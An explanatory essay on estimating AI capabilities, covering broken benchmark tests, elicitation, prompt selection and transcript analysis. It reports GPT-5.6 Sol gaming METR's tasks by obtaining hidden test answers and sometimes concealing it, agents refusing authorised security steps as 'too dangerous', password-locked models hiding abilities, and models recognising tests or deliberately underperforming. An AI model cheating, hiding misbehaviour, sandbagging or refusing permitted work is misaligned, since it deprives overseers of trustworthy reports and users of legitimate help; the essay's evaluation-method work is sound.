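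OpenAI's audit was also better suited to finding tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient, because it looked only at problems that a model often failed. When OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement, it found both kinds. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so a model could pass with an incomplete fix.

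The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. On the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, and the model may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements in others. We therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low without looking at which tasks the model passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from records of past changes to the programs.

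### An agent that pursues the score

Copying of this kind can make a measurement almost useless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. That is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem as intended. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

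| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An example with invented numbers shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 honestly, fails 4 and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's time horizon by the first calculation and shorter by the other two.

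Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably understates what the model could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. This method could instead overstate the model's ability if METR missed some cheating and counted it as success. The 270-hour estimate almost certainly overstates the model's ability to do the tasks as intended, because a model that finds an answer may not be able to work it out.

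Discarding the attempts avoids bias only if the model was equally likely to cheat on easy and hard tasks. If it cheated more on hard ones, the remaining tasks are too easy and the 71-hour estimate is too high. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR therefore considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. Its longest tasks were a weak point even without cheating. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

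METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's overall ability from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that it did not change its conclusions because of this review.

GPT-5.6 Sol may not have misread its instructions. METR believes that the wording of a task and the prompts in a harness can affect how often a model cheats, so ambiguous rules may explain some of the behaviour. But some of the strategies broke the rules of the task, and METR reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. A subject that hides what it has done probably has some idea that the tester wanted something else, whereas Clever Hans had no way of knowing that anyone wanted him to count.

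A tester could test this by giving the model the same tasks with and without an explicit rule against the strategies it had used. If the model cheated because it misunderstood the task, the rule should greatly reduce the cheating. If the model understood the task and pursued the score anyway, the rule might make little difference, and the tester would still not know how many of the tasks the model could have solved honestly.

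## Eliciting and auditing an AI capability estimate

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. Evaluators can prevent some such problems by deciding, before they see any scores, what they want to measure and how hard they will try to elicit it. They then have to find out why the model fails when it does, and report enough detail for others to check the estimate.

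### Stating the claim

The claim "the model can do arithmetic" is too vague to test. It leaves open how large the numbers are, how often the model has to be right, and whether it may use a calculator. An evaluator should settle these points first, because they determine which questions to ask and which conditions are fair.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability in a way that allows for a model misunderstanding the task. Roughly, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed if it tried. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. The words "if it tried" exclude cases where the model was doing something other than the task, whether its answer was right or wrong.

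Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task when this is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that models have intentions. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "+" becomes "plus". A model told to reply 57 to everything would still reply 57 after the number changed. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would probably give a new answer when only the wording changed.

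When the sentence contained "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model usually gave the same answer whatever the character had seen, so by this standard it was mostly not attempting to judge beliefs.

Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding outputs that fail the test for trying and judging the model on the rest. This is risky if the ability is weak. A model that is bad at addition might answer 57 to one wording of a problem and 58 to another. It would then count as not trying, and the evaluator would discard a genuine error. Harding and Sharadin reduce the risk by asking evaluators to choose the test in advance, and by warning against broad claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. Evaluators should also report how many outputs they discarded and what the score would be if those counted as failures.

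The claim should also specify whether it is about the model or a product built on it. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, the product can't provide harmful answers even though the model can still produce them. Similarly, someone who has memorised which vases in an auction house are forgeries can do the job there without being able to detect forgeries anywhere else.

### Setting the elicitation effort

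Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and having several copies of it criticise one another's answers. The institute advises evaluators to measure a baseline and run a small pilot study first, so that they can tell how much a technique improves performance.

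The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have. That range covers many techniques and tasks, so an evaluator can't use it to correct a particular score. But it suggests that a model given a quick test with a basic prompt can score like one from a generation earlier. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

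How hard an evaluator should work to elicit a capability depends on the claim. An estimate of what a skilled attacker could do with a model should allow for the attacker's expertise, tools and computing budget, while an estimate of how well the model will serve an ordinary customer should use the sort of prompt a customer would write.

Evaluators also need to fix the number of tries. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Counting the best of ten is reasonable if the user could recognise the right answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works. If only the scorer knows which answer is right, the user would have to choose among the ten without help.

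### Choosing a prompt on separate items

An evaluator who compares models has to decide whether to give them all the same prompt. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way. But the prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly provides little evidence about its ability.

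In 2022, Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts in their HELM test suite. They regarded prompting as something the user does, and hoped that future models would all work with the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses what a model can do with what a user can do with it. Their objection seems right if the claim is about the model's ability, but HELM's approach is more useful for a company that plans to swap one model for another without rewriting its prompts.

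It helps to vary the format and examples as well as the wording. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by getting the model to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is trying. If examples help a great deal and step-by-step reasoning hardly helps, the evaluator has some reason to suspect that the model misunderstood the task. This inference is tentative because examples can also teach the model how to do the task.

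Choosing the best of many prompts inflates the score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of ten prompts, and the evaluator tries them all on a 50-item test. Each score will vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 61%, even though no prompt is better than the others.

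| Items in the test | Best of 3 prompts | Best of 10 prompts | Best of 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 61% | 66% |
| 200 | 53% | 55% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 52% | 54% |

If a developer tried 50 prompts on its own model and three on an equally capable rival, its own model would score about 66% on the 50-item test and the rival about 56%. In a fair comparison, the developer can use different prompts for different models but should put the same effort into finding them.

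In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the prompts' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten would average about 58%. The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and measuring accuracy on another. In the example, the winning prompt would on average score 50% on the new items. A prompt that is really better than the others should keep most of its advantage.

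This is harder with agent tests, which may include only a few dozen long tasks. An evaluator could choose the prompt on shorter tasks of the same kind and keep the long ones for the final measurement. The network also asks evaluators to record each revision, why they made it and how it affected the results, so that a reader can at least see how many prompts they chose from.

### Reading transcripts

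The transcript of what a model did often gives some indication of why it failed, which the score doesn't show. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents made ten attempts at each challenge and did unexpectedly badly. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" picked up only some of these cases, because models refuse in many different ways.

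Evaluators can rarely read every transcript, so Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling successes as well as failures, including runs that nearly used up the allowed number of steps and successes that took suspiciously few. They also suggest reading runs in which a model failed an easy task after solving much harder ones. A lack of ability doesn't easily explain such a failure, so the easy task may be unclear or broken.

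Dubois and colleagues recommend dealing with faults in the test environment first. If a program the agent needs is missing, the transcript may contain an error such as "command not found", and the failure provides no evidence about the agent's ability. An agent that has misunderstood the task does competent work towards the wrong goal. If the agent pursues the right goal with working tools and still fails, inability is the most plausible explanation. These judgements can be wrong, so the evaluator should repair the suspected fault, or clarify the instructions, and run the task again.

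Rerunning is also better than leaving out the bad runs. If the agents refused mostly on the harder challenges, discarding the refusals would make them look more capable than they are, as discarding the cheating attempts might have done for GPT-5.6 Sol. A prompt that makes clear that the exercise is authorised might turn some refusals into real attempts.

Successful runs can be misleading as well. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell (2026) describes a study in which she and her colleagues gave people and reasoning models a simplified version of ARC, the grid puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3. Solvers had to work out a rule from examples, apply it to a new grid and state it in words. When they produced the right grid, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, and people about 90%. In some cases the models had relied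 on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle, although the designers meant those numbers to be arbitrary.

A stated rule may not be the one the model used. Mitchell replies that the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they produced, even when both were wrong. This is reasonable evidence that the rules and grids were connected, though a model could also work out the rule from its own answer.

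### Estimating several abilities at once

Transcripts help with single runs. An evaluator with results from many tasks that make different demands can also use the pattern of successes and failures to infer which ability is missing. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical method for this in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. An agent that fails to find a reward behind a wall may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may have forgotten where the reward went or may be unable to get round the wall. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, the first explanation becomes more likely.

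The researchers first applied the method to 68 agents that competitors had entered in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. They used 69 simple tasks in which the reward varied in size, distance and position. Leaving out position and random noise, their model was roughly:

P(success) = *f*(navigation − distance) × *f*(vision − smallness)

The function *f* rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as an ability increases relative to the demand on it, and equals one half when the two are equal. The model multiplies the two terms because neither skill can make up for the lack of the other. An agent probably has poor vision if it usually fails with small rewards, even nearby ones, and probably navigates badly if it usually fails with distant rewards, even large ones.

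The calculation starts by treating every level of each ability as about equally plausible, then gives more weight to the combinations of levels that best predict the agent's results. This gives a range for each ability, which can be wide. One agent that succeeded on 54% of tasks had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Even so, for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the method predicted results on new tasks better than their overall success rates did.

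Nobody knew the contestants' real abilities, so the researchers also split into two teams for a blind test. One team simulated 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to infer them from the agents' results on object-permanence tests. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did particularly well with agents that understood hidden objects but had some other specific weakness.

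However, the method missed the agents that the researchers called "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the last place they had seen the reward. It also misjudged an agent that understood hidden objects only when they were under cups, because the method's model didn't include the type of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 for all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the model. Evaluators can use the method to compare explanations they have thought of, but not to find a wrong rule that nobody considered.

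In principle, evaluators could treat working out what the task is as one more ability. They would need some tasks that state the goal clearly and others that leave it vague but otherwise make the same demands. If an agent did badly only on the vague ones, they would attribute its failures to trouble working out the task.

### Further training when prompts fail

Some abilities may not appear with any prompt the evaluator tries. The evaluator can then train the model a little more on examples of the task and test it on new items. Harding and Sharadin regard the trained model as strictly a different model. But if it succeeds after very little training compared with the original amount, they count this as indirect evidence that the first model already had the ability. They also suggest measuring how hard the ability is to bring out by the amount of training required.

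It is unclear how much training is too much. Firestone discusses image-recognition networks that labeled a picture of a cat as an elephant if the cat had the texture of elephant skin. When researchers trained networks on images in which texture didn't help identify the object, they began to classify by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but their earlier training had never required it. This seems too generous, because the researchers used a whole new training set. The result shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but it is weak evidence about what the original networks could do.

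One possible control is to give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability, such as a much smaller one. If the smaller model reaches a similar score, the training probably taught the ability. If only the larger model improves, it is more likely to have had the ability already, though it may just learn faster.

Researchers can test elicitation techniques on models whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* compares techniques on models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they can tell when a technique fails to elicit it. They have no such check for an ordinary model, and people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release. An evaluator who fails to elicit an ability should therefore report what they tried.

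### Comparing a model with people

A claim that a model is better or worse than people requires the same care with the human group. The people and the model should get equivalent instructions and a similar amount of practice, as Lampinen's retest of nested grammar showed. Firestone proposes three rules for a fair comparison and gives a case where each one changed the result.

*Limiting machines like humans.* Changes to a picture of a cat that are too small for a person to notice can make a network label it a dog. A network reads the image file directly, while a person sees it on a screen through imperfect eyes, so the network's mistake may not show that networks and people process images very differently, as some researchers took it to. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks after the image had passed through a model of the human retina. The altered cats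 looked somewhat like dogs to people too, and people who saw them only briefly tended to call them dogs.

*Limit humans like machines.* Zhou and Firestone did this when they made people choose from a list of labels, as the networks had to.

*A fair comparison gives each subject a task that suits it.* People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the piece is below a certain size. Ullman and colleagues tested networks on pieces chosen to suit people, found that the networks' accuracy declined gradually, and concluded that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. When Funke and colleagues tested a network on pieces chosen to suit it, its accuracy dropped sharply too.

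The last rule gives researchers the most freedom, and they could misuse it by changing the task until people and machines look alike. They should decide beforehand what counts as a suitable task for each group.

Some differences between people and machines remain even when a comparison follows the rules. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. All nine performed at or near chance. Sharper vision couldn't explain the people's success, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone therefore considers this a deep difference between people and those networks. The result isn't evidence about current models, which have different designs and far more training.

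### Advice from the study of animals and infants

Mitchell and Voudouris and colleagues both want AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study animals and infants. Voudouris and colleagues organise their advice around two errors, failing to credit a system with an ability it has and crediting it with one it lacks. Mitchell offers six principles:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.
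2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to test the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Try to find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

The two sets of advice overlap a good deal, since both include using controls and checking what else a test requires. Mitchell emphasises repeating other people's work more. Her main example is a 2007 study in which infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill while another puppet either helped or hindered it. The infants mostly reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer kind behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only when it was helped. When they had the climber bounce in the hindering scene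 instead, the infants preferred the hinderer. The original study's first author replied in 2015 with new experiments, but a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this kind of dispute, partly because conferences undervalue work that repeats or extends earlier studies. Her criticism seems fair, and the exchange over letter strings shows the benefits of such disputes. Mitchell uses her own work with Lewis on shuffled alphabets to illustrate the third principle. But Webb and colleagues argued that the shuffled alphabet had added a counting problem, the sort of obstacle to avoid under the fifth principle. An evaluator who varies the items should therefore check that the variation hasn't made the task harder in some unrelated way.

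Voudouris and colleagues' example of the opposite error has a similar weakness. They compare image-recognition networks with Clever Hans because image changes that people can't see make the networks' accuracy collapse. This suggests that the networks rely on superficial features, but Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with the model retina suggests that at least part of the difference between networks and people comes from the limits of human eyes.

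### When a model recognises a test

A model may also work out that it is being tested. AgentHarm is a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Dubois and colleagues report that its error messages showed a file path to the test files containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that this had revealed the evaluation to the model.

The cues that a task is a test can be subtle. Cybench's instructions told the agents that they were solving security tasks but did not mention an evaluation. However, real break-ins don't usually end with finding a flag, so a model that had read about capture-the-flag contests could easily have guessed that it was being tested.

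Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters much less for claims about what it can do than for claims about what it will normally do. A model that proves a theorem during a test can prove the theorem, whether or not it knows it is being tested. Success is weaker evidence of ability if the model recognises the particular question and remembers the answer, as some did with SWE-bench Verified. But a model may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real, so its behaviour in a test may not show what it will normally do.

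Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in 85% of test runs. Its transcripts suggest that it recognised the test in 60% of the runs, and it refused in 95% of those but only 70% of the others. The 70% figure may be the better estimate of how often it would refuse in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. This comparison is uncertain, because the model may have recognised the test more often when the request was blatant, and it may also recognise a test without mentioning it. A better experiment would run the same requests with and without the suspected cue, such as a revealing file name.

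More generally, a model that recognises a test could deliberately do worse than it can, in which case its score would underestimate its ability.

### Reporting a range

A single best score leaves out most of what an evaluator has learned. The table below uses invented numbers to show what a fuller report might contain. Training and prompt selection used different items from those scored in the table.

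| Condition | Score on 200 new items | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 42% | What a casual user would get |
| Median of ten prompts | 47% | How the model does with a typical careful prompt |
| Best of ten prompts | 54% | What a skilled user would get |
| Best prompt, after a little further training | 63% | What someone able to retrain the model would get |

The evaluator should pick both the median and the best prompt on the earlier items, to avoid choosing the prompt twice. With 200 items, the 95% confidence interval for the best prompt's score would still run from about 47% to 61%. The evaluator should report this interval separately from the range across conditions, because more items would narrow the interval but wouldn't improve the basic prompt.

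A range is more useful than one number because a government worried about misuse and a company choosing a customer-service system need different rows of the table. Publishing only the 63% will lead the company to expect too much of the model, and publishing only the 42% will lead the government to worry too little.

The report should also cover attempts that failed. The AI Security Institute has its researchers record negative as well as positive results, so that colleagues don't repeat their work. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. Registration makes it harder to change the claim once the scores are in. When a program marks the answers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare the program's marks with human judgements on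 a representative sample.

### A checklist for judging someone else's estimate

A reader who did not run the test can ask the following questions about it.

- Does the claim specify the task, the conditions and how reliable the model has to be?
- Who would put in as much elicitation effort as the evaluator did, and is that the person the claim is about?
- How many prompts did the evaluator try, and did the final score come from items that played no part in choosing among them?
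- In a comparison, did every model get the same scoring and a similar amount of effort?
- Did anyone read the transcripts, including those of successful runs?
- How many attempts did the evaluator discard, and what is the score if they count as failures?
- Could a model following a simpler rule, or remembering the answers, have got the same score?
- If the claim is that the model lacks an ability, did it pass an easier version of the test, and did the evaluator try further training?
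- If the estimate compares the model with people, did they get matching instructions, practice and answer options?
- Could the model have recognised the test, and would the claim still hold if it had?
- Does the report include a range across conditions, a confidence interval and the techniques that didn't work?
- Did the evaluator decide in advance when to stop revising the test?
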